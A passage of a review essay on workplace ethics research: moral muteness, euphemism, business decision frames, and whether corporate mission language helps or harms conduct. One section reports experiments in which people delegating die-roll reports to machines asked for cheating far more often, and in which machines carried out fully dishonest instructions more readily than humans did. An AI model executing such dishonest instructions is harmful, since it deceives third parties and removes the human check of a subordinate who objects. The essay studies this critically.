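Two coders then checked each reply for moral, operational and policy reasons. A reason was moral if the writer described the request as unethical, immoral, wrong or "not right", or appealed to their own integrity. It was operational if the writer mentioned financial harm to the company. It was a policy reason if the writer based the refusal on a company rule, a procedure or the need for a higher authority's permission.

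Of the 234 people, 86% gave no moral reason, while 68% cited policy. Most cited policy and nothing else.

| Reasons in the reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Policy only | 56% |
| None of the three | 20% |
| Two or three kinds together | 15% |
| Moral only | 5% |
| Operational only | 3% |

Judging by the published figures, about 33 participants gave a moral reason, and about 20 of them supported it with arguments about policy or money.

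Bisel and Kramer found no sign that rank affected how often people called the request unethical or cited policy. Rank did affect how often they talked about money. Among subordinates replying to a boss, 30% gave an operational reason, compared with 3% of coworkers replying to each other and 8% of supervisors replying to a subordinate. The 2011 experiment found the same pattern.

### Saving face

Bisel and Kramer explain these results with politeness theory, which Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed from the work of the sociologist Erving Goffman. In this theory, a person's "face" is their public image, and everyone wants to be approved of and to be free from interference. Any refusal interferes with what the other person is trying to do. Calling the request unethical also threatens their wish for approval, because it reflects badly on their character.

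The employee can avoid this by citing policy. If a rule forbids the cheque, the employee doesn't have to judge the boss, and the boss can still feel like a decent person who overlooked a rule. They didn't choose each other, and they probably have to work together the next morning.

There is some evidence that people at work worry that speaking up will harm their relationships, and that this worry is realistic. Bisel and Kramer cite interviews by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in which 85% of interviewees recalled keeping quiet with a supervisor about something important because they feared harming the relationship. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments on how people react to "moral objectors", who speak up or act against a morally questionable practice. Others saw the objectors as less warm, especially those with little power.

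In *Facework in Responding to Unethical Communication* (Valde and Henningsen, 2015), 355 people read about an unethical act at work, such as lying or intimidation, and rated how appropriate and effective various responses were. Disapproval softened by a compliment or a mention of shared goals rated highest, averaging 3.02 on a five-point scale, followed by dropping hints (2.67), blunt disapproval (2.52) and saying nothing (2.22). However, the blunt responses were also curt. In two of them the objector pointedly gave no reason, and in another voiced disapproval "forcefully". Their low ratings may reflect dislike of rudeness more than dislike of moral language, and a calm explanation of why the act was wrong might have done better.

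Politeness theory explains the results for rank less well. It predicts that people take more care with those who have power over them than with those who don't. Supervisors should therefore have felt fairly free to tell a subordinate that charging a private lunch to the company is unethical, yet they did so about as rarely as subordinates did. Perhaps the accusation is so serious that even a boss avoids it. Bisel and Kramer may also have missed a moderate difference, since they had only about 33 moral replies across three groups.

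People can be much blunter when they are the victims. In *The Roles of Hierarchy and Relational Closeness in Confrontations about Idea Stealing*, Ploeger-Lyons, Butler and Modaff (2022) asked 326 full-time workers what they would say to Casey, a colleague who had just presented their ideas in a meeting as Casey's own. Coders scored each reply from 0 (no confrontation or a deniable hint) to 4 (an open, unsoftened attack). Replies averaged 1.79 when Casey was a supervisor, 2.33 when Casey was a subordinate and 2.79 when Casey was a peer. A typical reply to a supervisor was "I'm confused about what happened during the meeting."

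The subordinates' caution fits politeness theory, but two other results don't. The theory predicts that closeness should matter, but it made no difference whether Casey was a friend, an acquaintance or someone the participant found difficult. Participants were also blunter with peers than with subordinates, over whom they had authority. Ploeger-Lyons and colleagues suggest this is because peers compete for promotion and recognition. Self-interest may therefore explain as much about how people object as politeness does.

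The coders scored directness, so the results don't show how many people used moral words. An earlier dissertation, *Confronting and Defending Unethical Behavior*, describes an experiment with the same number of people, nine scenarios and pattern of results, so the article probably reports the same data rather than a recent replication.

### What the 86% could mean

The scenario gave participants two reasons to refuse, the policy and the empty budget, but they had to supply the moral reason themselves, so it isn't surprising that so many of them mentioned policy. Bisel and Kramer respond that participants knew about all three kinds of reason, and that the 20% who used none of them show that people felt free to write what they liked. This is a fair answer to the charge that the scenario dictated the replies, but the scenario could still have strongly influenced them. A version with no policy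 to cite would be a better test, and Bisel and Kramer say it remains to be seen what people would do then.

The offence was also small. The researchers asked 75 randomly chosen participants whether the request was unethical, improper, morally wrong or corrupt, and their agreement averaged 4.24 out of 5, so they clearly saw something wrong with it. But they may still have thought "unethical" was too strong a word for a lunch, and some of the apparent muteness may just be a sense of proportion. People might speak more plainly about a product that could injure someone, or less plainly because the accusation would be much graver.

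The timing of the ethics question causes a less obvious problem. Bisel and Kramer rightly removed people who saw nothing unethical in the request, since those people had no moral concern to hold back. But they asked the question after participants had replied, and it contained the word "unethical". Some participants may not have thought of the request in that way until they read the question. If so, their replies were closer to ethical fading than to moral muteness. The 86% could include both people who held back a moral concern and people who didn't yet have one, and the experiment can't separate them.

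The coding rules may also make people seem more mute than they were. "That's against policy" can be a rebuke, depending on who says it and how. A few participants (2%) joked about the request, and one asked whether the next job would be driving the getaway car for a bank robbery. The boss would almost certainly notice the comparison with stealing, but the joke contains none of the moral words on the coders' list.

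Participants could have called the request unethical without risking their jobs or annoying a real boss, but most didn't. This suggests that moral objections could be even rarer in real offices. However, a real conversation usually lasts longer than one reply, and someone who first cites policy may become franker if the boss insists.

In research of this kind, people's imagined replies may not match their real conduct. *The individual and situational factors predicting unethical behaviour* (2025) reports repeating two older scenario experiments on misconduct at work with 2,218 people, and a follow-up in which 1,747 people reported their own conduct. The effects of people's circumstances, such as the influence of managers and peers, went in the same direction as in the original experiments but varied considerably in size. These studies did not test moral wording, but they are a reason to trust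 the direction of the moral mum effect more than the 86% figure.

### Private reasons and public memos

In an older experiment, participants stated their private reasons first, which avoids the problem of asking about ethics afterwards. In *Crafting social issues at work*, Sonenshein (2006) studied what he called issue crafting, in which people deliberately describe an issue in public in terms that differ from their private understanding of it.

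In *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007), MBA students each chose a social issue that mattered to them and gave their private reasons for caring about it. Half then read about a company that embraced corporate social responsibility, and half about one that shunned it. Each student then wrote a memo to a boss, a peer or a subordinate at the company, trying to persuade that person to care about the issue.

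The memos contained more economic reasons than the private statements did, such as the issue's importance to the company's "financial success", and fewer reasons based on values, such as the idea that everyone deserves fair treatment. Students shifted further towards economic reasons when they wrote to a boss or to the company that shunned social responsibility. According to *Money Talks*, an account from Rice Business, where Sonenshein now teaches, the gap between private belief and public wording shrinks as people gain power.

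Sonenshein divides issue crafting into "embellishing" some aspects of an issue and "subtracting" others. In Rice Business's example, a human resources manager wants her company to recruit a more diverse workforce to redress past discrimination. When she presents the idea to her superiors, she leaves out that moral reason and adds a commercial one, that diverse staff would help the company reach more customers.

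The students in Sonenshein's study were still aware of their moral reasons, since they had just given them to the researcher. They also changed their wording to suit the reader, which suggests that they chose it deliberately. These findings are much better evidence of muteness than the answer to a yes-or-no question at the end of a survey.

But the two texts had different purposes, so some gap would appear even if the students were entirely unafraid to talk about values. Someone trying to win over a boss has an obvious reason to mention profits, which someone explaining why they care about homelessness does not have. Sonenshein admires people who promote social causes inside businesses and told Conner that it "takes a lot of chutzpah". He regards fitting an argument to its audience as an important skill, though he accepts that the company may not recognise the true reasons for what it does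 and that employees may feel anxious about saying one thing and believing another.

Sonenshein's students talked less about values when they wrote to a boss, whereas the people refusing to pay for lunch in Bisel and Kramer's experiment avoided moral language about equally regardless of the other person's rank. The difference may come from the task. A student promoting a cause needs the boss's agreement, but an office manager can stop an improper payment just by not writing the cheque. Moral language was also so rare in the lunch experiment that it could hardly have been much rarer with a boss. In both experiments, people talked more about money when they addressed a boss, and this is the best-supported result on rank.

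### What brings moral objections out

If people hold back moral objections partly because they expect a bad reception, their boss's habits should affect whether they speak up. Bisel and Adame (2019), in *Encouraging Upward Ethical Dissent in Organizations*, tested the effect of how a boss usually talks. They asked 312 working adults to imagine an unethical request from a boss. One group read that the boss regularly talked about following your heart and gut feelings, and another read that the boss talked about following your intellect and logical reasoning. A comparison group read nothing about how the boss usually talked.

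People with the boss who valued gut feelings were more than twice as likely as the comparison group to object in explicitly moral terms. They also reported less anxiety about speaking. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, this may be because employees fear that if they voice a private ethical concern, they will have to defend it with sophisticated philosophical or religious arguments. A boss who takes gut feelings seriously makes it acceptable to say "this feels wrong" without giving such an argument.

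This would help with one kind of muteness. Many people can tell that something is wrong well before they can explain why, and if their workplace demands a worked-out argument, they will raise the concern late or not at all.

It is less clear whether talk of gut feelings made the difference. The summary reports no significant differences between the other conditions, so the experiment doesn't establish that praising intuition works better than praising reason. The researchers concede that the wording about intellect was unusual, which may have weakened its effect. Participants may also have pictured the boss who talked about feelings as kinder, and so felt safer with that boss.

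"More than twice as likely" could also describe a modest change. If 14% of the comparison group had objected in moral terms, as in the 2014 experiment, doubling that share would still leave 72% who didn't. And a boss who tells people to trust their gut may get more moral objections without getting better ones, since intuitions can be prejudiced or mistaken.

Colleagues as well as bosses may affect whether people speak up. Maryland Today's *How Your Coworkers' Morals Can Help You Do the Right Thing* describes research in which people who cared less about being moral spoke up about problems more often when their workgroup displayed its morals openly. The research also found that even people with a strong moral compass hesitated to speak up if they had a poor relationship with their supervisor. It measured how often people raised problems, regardless of their wording, so it is more relevant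 to silence than to moral language.

Bisel and Kramer recommend that leaders themselves call unethical requests unethical and tell stories about their own ethical failures. An employee who objects can then bring up the leader's story to make the objection sound less like an accusation. The proposal follows from the face-saving explanation, but their experiment didn't test it.

Bisel co-authored the 2011, 2014 and 2019 experiments, which all used written scenarios. The evidence would be much stronger if an unconnected group replicated the findings, especially by recording real conversations.

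### Refusing without the moral word

Bisel and Kramer worry about employees relying on policy every time they refuse an unethical request. No company can write a rule for every wrong, and people who have always cited a rule may have little practice at objecting without one. Moral muteness could also turn into ethical fading if employees came to think the company turns down such requests only because they break policy, but a single written reply can't show whether that happens.

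Bisel and Kramer describe all 234 participants as denying the request, although they don't separately report how many, if any, agreed to it. The coders recorded a policy reason only when the participant connected it to a refusal, so at least the 68% who cited policy must have refused. Refusal may be less common at work, because it is easier to refuse an imaginary boss than a real one. Valde and Henningsen cite a 2011 survey in which 35% of American employees who had observed misconduct didn't report it.

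Still, most of these people refused to write the cheque, as a moral objector would have done, but they didn't call anything unethical. If their replies were real emails, an investigator searching the company's records for moral language would find very little and could easily conclude that nobody had objected.

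## Experiments on euphemism and business framing

The experiments on voicing moral concerns recorded what people said, but not how their words affected other people's judgement. To test this effect, researchers describe the same act in two ways and compare how people judge it. If both descriptions contain the same facts, any difference in judgement comes from the wording. Some pairs of descriptions don't contain quite the same facts, which limits what the results show.

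### A milder word for the same act

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements about what somebody had done, each containing either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. For example, some read that Emily worked at a "meat processing plant" and others that she worked at a "slaughterhouse". People judged an action more favourably when they read the agreeable term, such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". In a separate study, Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski found the same with that pair of terms (Ohio University, 2019).

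These experiments compare a pleasant term with an unpleasant one, so they can't show which of the two influenced people. "Meat processing plant" may hide something about Emily's job, or "slaughterhouse" may provoke more disgust than the facts justify.

Participants rated both kinds of description as largely truthful and judged speakers who used them to be considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. This makes sense because nothing in the statements was false. In *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), lead researcher Alexander Walker said that avoiding false claims may give a speaker "plausible deniability". A manager who chooses a soft phrase to mislead therefore runs less risk than one who lies, and a manager who uses the same phrase out of habit may have the same effect on readers.

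Walker also pointed out that participants were judging fictional people and knew nothing about the speaker. Employees usually know a good deal about whoever wrote the memo, including what that person wants, so they may discount its wording.

In a later experiment, *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) had 38 people read short stories that ended with a plain word such as "lie", a milder one such as "conceal", or something harmless. Participants rated severity on a scale from 0 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.09 for plainly worded violations, 3.61 for euphemistic ones, and 0.74 for harmless endings.

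The milder word lowered severity ratings by about half a point, but participants still saw that somebody had done wrong, so the effect fell short of ethical fading. However, the researchers had asked participants to rate violations, so they were already looking for them. People in a product meeting get no such prompt. Experiments of this kind can show that a euphemism softens a moral judgement, but not whether it stops people from making one.

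The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the participants' brains. Plain words produced a stronger response than euphemisms about half a second after they appeared, at a stage that researchers associate with fitting a word into the wider story. The responses did not differ reliably at the earlier stage associated with retrieving the word's meaning. Gorodnicheva and colleagues conclude that euphemisms mainly affect how people evaluate an act, not how they first understand the word. However, harmless words also produced a stronger late response than euphemisms did, so the late response can't simply reflect moral alarm. The researchers suggest that the harmless endings stood out because most of the stories ended badly.

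### Six company decisions in two wordings

*‘Let’s call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* (Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi, 2021) reports an experiment with 680 people in France. Half of them rated six unethical company decisions and the other half rated six ethical ones, each described in either plain or euphemistic terms. The scale ran from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical), and participants also said whether they would sign a petition about each decision. These are the results for the unethical decisions.

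| Plain wording | Milder wording | Average rating, plain and milder | Would sign a petition against it, plain and milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Polluted" a river | "Discharged effluents" into it | 1.18 and 1.08 | 84% and 84% |
| Spread "sewage sludge" on farmland | Spread "biosolids" | 2.35 and 3.18 | 48% and 35% |
| "Fired several employees" | Invited them to continue their careers "in more promising sectors" | 3.52 and 4.71 | 11% and 6% |
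| Paid officials a "bribe" | Paid them a "soft commission" | 1.56 and 2.00 | 53% and 50% |
| Used a supplier that employs "young children" | Used one that hires "young employees under the legal working age" | 1.18 and 1.76 | 80% and 65% |
| Used "moral harassment" to make staff resign without compensation | Had to increase "professional constraints", leading to "voluntary termination" | 1.11 and 3.00 | 81% and 28% |

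Participants rated five of the six decisions as more ethical when the wording was milder. The rating for the layoffs moved from the unethical half of the scale to the ethical half.

The harassment example produced by far the largest change, but its two versions differ in their facts. In the plain one, the company harassed people to avoid paying them compensation. The milder one leaves out both the harassment and the motive, so its readers judged a firm where conditions got harder and some people left. Similarly, an employee under the legal working age might be fifteen, which is older than most people picture when they read "young children". And some readers probably didn't know that biosolids are treated sewage.

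The bribery example is a much cleaner test because both versions give the size of the payment (€200,000), who received it and the €5 million contract it was meant to secure. The milder term raised the rating by less than half a point and made no detectable difference to how many people would sign a petition. The six examples suggest that a euphemism has much more effect when it removes facts than when it only softens the name of something the text still describes. This supports judging a term by the information it hides, though six examples are too few to establish a rule.

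In the river example, by contrast, people judged the euphemism "discharged effluents" slightly more harshly than "polluted", perhaps because "effluents" sounds poisonous. The difference was only a tenth of a point, and it became statistically marginal once the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds and attitudes, so it is fair to conclude that this euphemism had no effect.

Euphemisms can also backfire. Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016), in *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism*, found that people viewed someone described as having special needs more negatively than someone described as having a disability. Neither a company nor an outside reader can assume that a gentler term will soften people's reactions.

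For the ethical decisions, Farrow and colleagues used wording that inflated the company's merit. In the plain version, one company "does not spread sewage sludge". In the inflated version, it "goes beyond regulations" by refraining from contaminating farmland. The inflated wording, which also adds the claim that the law would have allowed worse, raised the average rating from 5.36 to 6.37 and the share of people who would sign a petition in support from 40% to 61%. Inflated wording did not significantly change how people judged a company that had avoided layoffs.

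Farrow and colleagues found that, with one exception among the ethical decisions, people who thought companies hypocritical were about as susceptible to euphemisms as everybody else. They had expected euphemisms not to work on these people. The result counts against the hope that employees will discount soft wording because they know its author stands to gain from it, although distrusting companies in general is different from knowing a particular author.

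### How much the facts help

In their fourth experiment, Walker and colleagues gave some participants a factual account of the event along with the loaded term. The choice of term still influenced these participants, but less than it influenced people who were given only the short statement.

Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, ran experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 people. Here too, participants thought the wrongdoing less severe and were less keen to punish it when it was described in milder terms. Having participants reinterpret the euphemism in plain terms reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A writer who opens with "soft commission" and later explains that this means a bribe may therefore leave readers with a milder view than one who writes "bribe" from the start.

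Both results suggest that wording influences people less when they know more about a decision. An engineer who has read the transcripts in which an assistant gave dangerous medical advice already has the details that Walker supplied, and won't forget them because the problem is called a "known issue". An executive or board member who reads only a summary depends much more on its wording. The General Motors chief executive who learned of the stalling cars from a presentation about warranty costs was in this position.

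This is only limited reassurance about experts, because people tend to be expert in one part of a product. Somebody who knows exactly how a filter works may not know who gets hurt when it fails, and on that question they depend on wording as much as anyone. None of these experiments tested specialists on decisions in their own field. Being thoughtful also may not help in the way that knowing the facts does. Gorodnicheva and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were no less affected by euphemisms than people who don't, though 38 participants are too few to rule out a modest difference.

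Some evidence comes from professionals outside the laboratory. Farrow and colleagues summarise a 2017 study by Kate Suslava of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors and analysts. When managers used more euphemisms for bad news, such as "headwinds", the company's shares did worse afterwards. Suslava interprets this to mean that the euphemisms misled investors, so the share price took longer to reflect the bad news. If so, even people with money at stake can miss what a euphemism conceals. But managers may also use more euphemisms when the trouble is deeper than the current figures show, in which case the shares would have fallen whatever they had said.

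### Plain words can slant a judgement too

Replacing product vocabulary with moral terms would not make a company's documents neutral. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* tested the effect of "victim" in five disputes and found that the word changed many participants' judgments, even after accounting for their existing attitudes, which were also strong predictors. When people disagree about whether somebody was wronged, calling that person a victim assumes that they were.

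A group may also reward people for using its own terms. Walker's doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), extends the earlier work to American politics in eight experiments with 4,828 participants. Liberals might say that a bill would "expand voting rights", and conservatives that it would "reduce election security". A neutral speaker would say that it relaxes voter ID requirements and expands mail-in voting. Partisans thought speakers who used their own side's language were more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than neutral speakers, and that those who used the other side's language were less so. The slanted descriptions also increased disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about the events themselves.

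If companies work like political parties, an employee who describes a launch in neutral terms may seem slightly less trustworthy than one who uses the company's preferred language, even if neither has criticised anything. Employees would then have a reason to adopt product or mission language even when they had no concern to hide. This is a guess, because colleagues at one firm are not political rivals and usually have to reach agreement.

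### Judging a stranger and deciding for oneself

Almost all of these participants made a single judgment about a stranger's conduct, with nothing at stake. The worry about product language concerns people who repeatedly make their own decisions on matters that affect their careers.

Farrow and colleagues treat a 2016 study by Terri Rittenburg and two colleagues as the nearest forerunner of their own work. They report that its participants read about business situations and said whether they would take a certain action. Participants were more likely to call the action appropriate, and to say they would take it, when it was described in euphemistic terms. Oversight of the decision did not significantly affect what they thought of the action, but it did affect whether they intended to take it. This looks more like prudence than ethical fading, because people who no longer saw anything doubtful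 in the action would have had no reason to care about oversight.

Even here, participants only stated an intention about a single imaginary case. Someone at a company may use the same phrase every week for years, and the experiments don't show what effect that has. Farrow and colleagues say they could not examine how long the effect lasts. A euphemism might lose its effect as people come to associate it with what it stands for. Or it might become so familiar that people stop thinking of the plain word, as Carol Cohn did for a time among the nuclear strategists.

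### From an ethical decision to a business one

Euphemisms rename an act, while a decision frame changes the kind of question a person thinks they are answering. The best-known experiment on decision frames involved a fine.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, had participants play managers in a polluting industry who had to decide whether to keep an agreement to run expensive equipment that cleaned their emissions. Everyone would gain if all the managers kept the agreement, but each could do better by leaving the expense to the others. Some participants faced a weak system of inspections and fines for breaking the agreement, and others faced none.

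In the first two experiments, people cooperated less under a weak penalty than under no penalty, even though a fine makes cheating more expensive. Results from the second experiment suggested that this happened because the penalty led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one.

From this, the researchers built a two-step model. In the first step, the signalling effect, people infer from the existence of a penalty what kind of decision they face. In the second, the processing effect, that perception determines what they consider. People who see an ethical decision ask what is right and give little weight to the size of the fine, while people who see a business decision compare the fine with the cost of running the equipment and leave it off if the fine is small. The third experiment supported the processing effect. The model implies that a stronger penalty should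 make people who already think in business terms more likely to run the equipment, because it changes the result of their calculation.

In this experiment, an institutional arrangement changed the frame without any euphemism, and it could presumably do the same in an office where everybody spoke plainly. If failing a safety review means only a mild delay, a team might start to see failing as worth the delay. The review's design would cause that effect, and rewriting its documents in moral language might not undo it.

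In a passage quoted by The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), Tenbrunsel writes that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision through an ethical frame, compared with about 44% of those who saw the same decision through a business frame. She was discussing the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead against the engineers' recommendation after managers at the contractor were asked to make a "management decision". The gap of fifty points is much larger than any in the experiments on euphemism. But it would be misleading if participants had chosen the frame themselves, because people who care about behaving well are probably more likely to see a decision as an ethical one in the first place. The frame would then be more a sign of their conduct than a cause of it. In the Challenger case, the effect of a phrase used the night before the launch also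 can't be separated from the effect of the pressure everyone was under.

Experiments in which researchers assign the label avoid self-selection. Rees and colleagues describe studies in which people were less generous when a game was called the "Wall Street" game than when the same game, with identical payoffs, was called the "community" game. Anders Biel and John Thøgersen found in 2007 that explicitly presenting social dilemmas as moral situations increased contributions to the common good.

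Rees and colleagues think the labels made moral concerns more or less prominent. A simpler possibility is that players used the labels to predict each other's behaviour. Somebody who hears "Wall Street" may cooperate less because they expect the other player to be greedy, without losing sight of the moral concerns. Similarly, employees who hear "this is a business decision" may mainly learn which arguments their colleagues will accept. They would then have a reason to keep quiet about moral concerns, even if their moral judgement hadn't changed.

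### What a business frame does to people's thinking

Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021), in *It's Just Business*, first showed that putting people in a business frame rather than an ethical one made them misrepresent information more. They then identified three differences in how people thought in the two frames. In the business frame, people weighed costs and benefits more, showed less concern for others, and thought less abstractly, attending more to the practical details of what they were doing and less to its wider purpose.

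In a preliminary test with 100 people, two coders read what participants had written and found all three differences. In their last set of experiments, the researchers manipulated each way of thinking directly and could weaken or strengthen the frame's effect on misrepresentation. This is the strongest part of the research, because it suggests that the harm comes from particular habits of thought that people can change while still discussing business. If people in a product meeting ask who else a decision affects, they might recover much of what the business frame leaves out, without using the word "ethics".

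Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann report in their notes that they at first expected a business frame to make people focus more on themselves, as Rees and colleagues think a large prize does. They dropped the hypothesis after finding no support for it in their early studies. Business frames seem to work by making people think less about others, and may not make them focus more on themselves.

In a business frame, people for whom being moral was an important part of their identity misrepresented information as much as people who cared less about it. If this holds in workplaces, a company can't rely on hiring conscientious people to protect it from the frame's effects. But the misrepresentation shows only that people behaved worse, not that they failed to notice the ethical issue.

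The effect of framing can also depend on time pressure. Rees and colleagues describe experiments by Mary Kern and Dolly Chugh (2009), who presented the same negotiation either as a chance to gain something or as a risk of losing it. Negotiators who faced a loss were more likely to seek inside information and to lie, but this difference disappeared when they were not under time pressure. Staff face both conditions when they discuss a release as a lead they are about to lose and expect a rival to launch any day. Giving them an extra week to think may therefore help more than changing how they describe the release.

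Rees and colleagues support their account of losses partly with a 2011 paper by Francesca Gino and Joshua Margolis, which links risk-seeking to unethical conduct. Journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers over concerns about the data, and she has denied falsifying data. The retractions don't show a problem with the 2011 paper, but Kern and Chugh's experiments are safer evidence for the account.

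### Reminders of money

If a fine can put people in a business frame, a much slighter cue might too. In *Seeing Green* (2013), Maryam Kouchaki and colleagues exposed participants to money in passing, for example by having them unscramble sentences that contained words about it. These participants were then more willing to behave unethically than others who had seen neutral material, and the researchers traced the effect to a business decision frame. On this account, opening a meeting with a revenue chart could lower everyone's standards before anybody discusses the product.

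The wider research on "money priming", as psychologists call this technique, has not held up well. In the first Many Labs project (2014), in which dozens of research groups repeated well-known experiments, showing people a faint picture of banknotes had no detectable effect on their support for the existing social system. More than 6,000 people took part in that test. Paul Lodder and colleagues (2019) combined 246 money-priming experiments and found a modest average effect, but also clear signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures.

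The Many Labs test measured political attitudes, not honesty, so it doesn't directly refute Kouchaki's result. But her experiments relied on the same kind of slight, incidental cue. Until someone repeats them on a large scale with the analysis fixed in advance, they only weakly support the claim that background commercial words affect people's ethics. The evidence is better where the frame is part of the decision itself, as with the fines and the negotiations.

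### Giving a machine a goal

Product language contains many goals, such as raising engagement or winning a market. A goal specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it, and recent experiments with AI suggest that this makes it easier to ask for dishonesty.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a standard test of honesty in which people report the result of a die roll and earn more for higher numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them. One group of those using the machine wrote rules stating which number it should report for each roll. Another group set a goal on a dial that ran from maximising accuracy to maximising profit.

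About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave explicit rules and between 12% and 16% when they only had to set a goal. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that requests for cheating increased when people could bring about dishonesty "without telling the machine what to do", whether they had chosen to delegate or had to.

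The rule-writers and the goal-setters wanted the same money and could get it by telling the same lie. The rule-writers had to write the lie down as an instruction, such as to report a six when the die shows two, while the goal-setters could turn a dial towards profit without putting the lie into words. Jackall's superior, who kept asking for "best thinking", avoided being explicit in much the same way.

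What participants were thinking is less clear. Some goal-setters may not have thought about how the machine would raise profits, which would be close to ethical fading. Others must have understood, since accuracy was at the other end of the dial, and welcomed not having to ask for cheating explicitly. The dial itself may also have contributed to the low figure, because even a slight move away from accuracy meant asking for some cheating. Someone writing rules can't as easily cheat a little without noticing.

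Still, of all the experiments on wording and frames, this one comes closest to how a company gives instructions. Participants made their own decision for real money, and the options differed mainly in how explicit the participants had to be. A manager who tells a team to raise the number of daily users is in a similar position to a participant turning the dial. If the easiest way to reach the target is to exploit lonely people, the manager never has to ask for that.

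In an ordinary office, the team can object. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human subordinate who refuses, or who asks "do you mean we should lie?", makes the manager state a rule that they had avoided stating by setting only a goal. Companies that give more of this work to AI agents will have fewer people who can ask that question.

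## Studies of what moral mission language does

A company whose staff constantly describe its mission as curing disease or protecting the public isn't mute in Bird and Waters's sense, because they are using moral language. The experiments on euphemism and business frames mostly compared moral or plain wording with milder or more commercial wording, so they don't show what happens when the moral wording comes from the company itself.

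There are two opposed predictions about moral mission language. The first is that it makes bad conduct easier. Employees who believe that their employer does a lot of good may feel entitled to be less careful. They may also think the mission justifies a harm, which Bandura calls moral justification. Anyone who raises doubts may look disloyal to a good cause, so others who share those doubts may keep quiet.

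The second prediction is that mission talk keeps people aware of ethics, because it reminds them that their decisions can help or hurt somebody and gives critics a standard that their leaders have already accepted. For example, an objection based on the organization's promise to protect patients is harder to dismiss than one based on a personal feeling that something is wrong.

Most of the relevant research tests something close to a mission statement, such as an employer's gift to charity or a moral quotation in an email.

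### Workers whose employer gave to charity

Some evidence for the first prediction comes from an experiment whose participants thought they were doing an ordinary job. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe images. According to Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, workers got 10% of their fee in advance and the full fee for any document they reported as illegible. They could therefore cheat by taking the advance and leaving, or by reporting a clear image as illegible.

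Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* reports that workers who read that the employer would give money to UNICEF's education programmes were 20% more likely to cheat. When the message said the donation was made "on behalf of the workers", the number of cheaters was 30% higher than in the comparison group. These are relative increases, so if 20 in every 100 workers cheat anyway, a 20% increase means that 24 do. The published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021) covers more than 1,500 workers and puts the increase at 24%.

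List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, the proposed tendency to behave worse after doing, or being credited with, something good. Their best evidence is the "on behalf of the workers" message, because it gave the workers credit for the gift. In a second experiment, cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage to charity and by 53% when they moved 29%. But those workers also earned less, so resentment about pay could explain the rise just as well.

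The workers might also have distrusted the employer's motives. Cassar and Meier (2017) argue in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* that workers treat a charitable incentive as a clue to what kind of firm they are dealing with, and that it can backfire if the firm seems to be using it for profit. In their research, as Chicago Booth describes it, temporary workers wrote advertising slogans and could then write a second set. 61% did so when the firm offered no donation, compared with 52% when it offered one. A worker who reads that a stranger is giving to charity "on your behalf" may feel manipulated or guess that such a generous employer won't check the work.

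Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite pattern. Full-time US workers said they would be less likely to lie to a socially responsible employer because they would feel worse about it. These were stated intentions, whereas List and Momeni recorded what their workers did.

List himself has evidence of the benefits. With Daniel Hedblom and Brent Hickman, he set up a data-entry business and hired 170 part-time workers. Telling potential applicants that the work would help underprivileged children attracted 26% more applicants, nearly as large an effect as raising the pay from $11 to $15 an hour. The people who took the job after being told this also worked faster and for longer hours.

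How employees feel about the work may help reconcile these results. *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?* reports two field studies and an experiment in which people who found their work meaningful were more helpful and generous if their employer was socially responsible, while those who found little meaning in it were less helpful and generous if their employer was. Transcribing images for a stranger offers very little meaning, so List and Momeni may have tested mission talk where it was most likely to fail.

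### Wrongdoing for the organisation's sake

The cheats in List and Momeni's study took money from their employer. People usually worry instead that devoted employees of mission-driven companies will harm outsiders to help the company. Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell studied this in 2010 and called it "unethical pro-organisational behaviour", which includes hiding a product's faults from customers. In two field studies, people who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to behave this way if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

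A mission could encourage unethical behavior on the company's behalf by giving employees a reason to identify with the company and a justification for the harm. An employee who would never lie to a customer for a bonus might do so to keep a life-saving project going. The 2010 research doesn't establish this, since Umphress and her colleagues studied identification rather than mission language, and people can identify with a company that has no moral purpose.

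Findings about helpfulness don't rule out dishonesty on the firm's behalf. Employees who find their work meaningful may help colleagues, give more to charity and never steal from the firm, yet still mislead a regulator to benefit it. The same mission could make staff more honest with their employer and less honest with everyone else.

### A moral quotation in an email

Desai and Kouchaki (2016) tested the second prediction in *Moral Symbols*, which examined whether employees can discourage a boss from wrongdoing by displaying a moral symbol. Kouchaki also led the earlier experiments in which reminders of money made people more willing to behave unethically. The new experiments exposed people to a moral cue instead.

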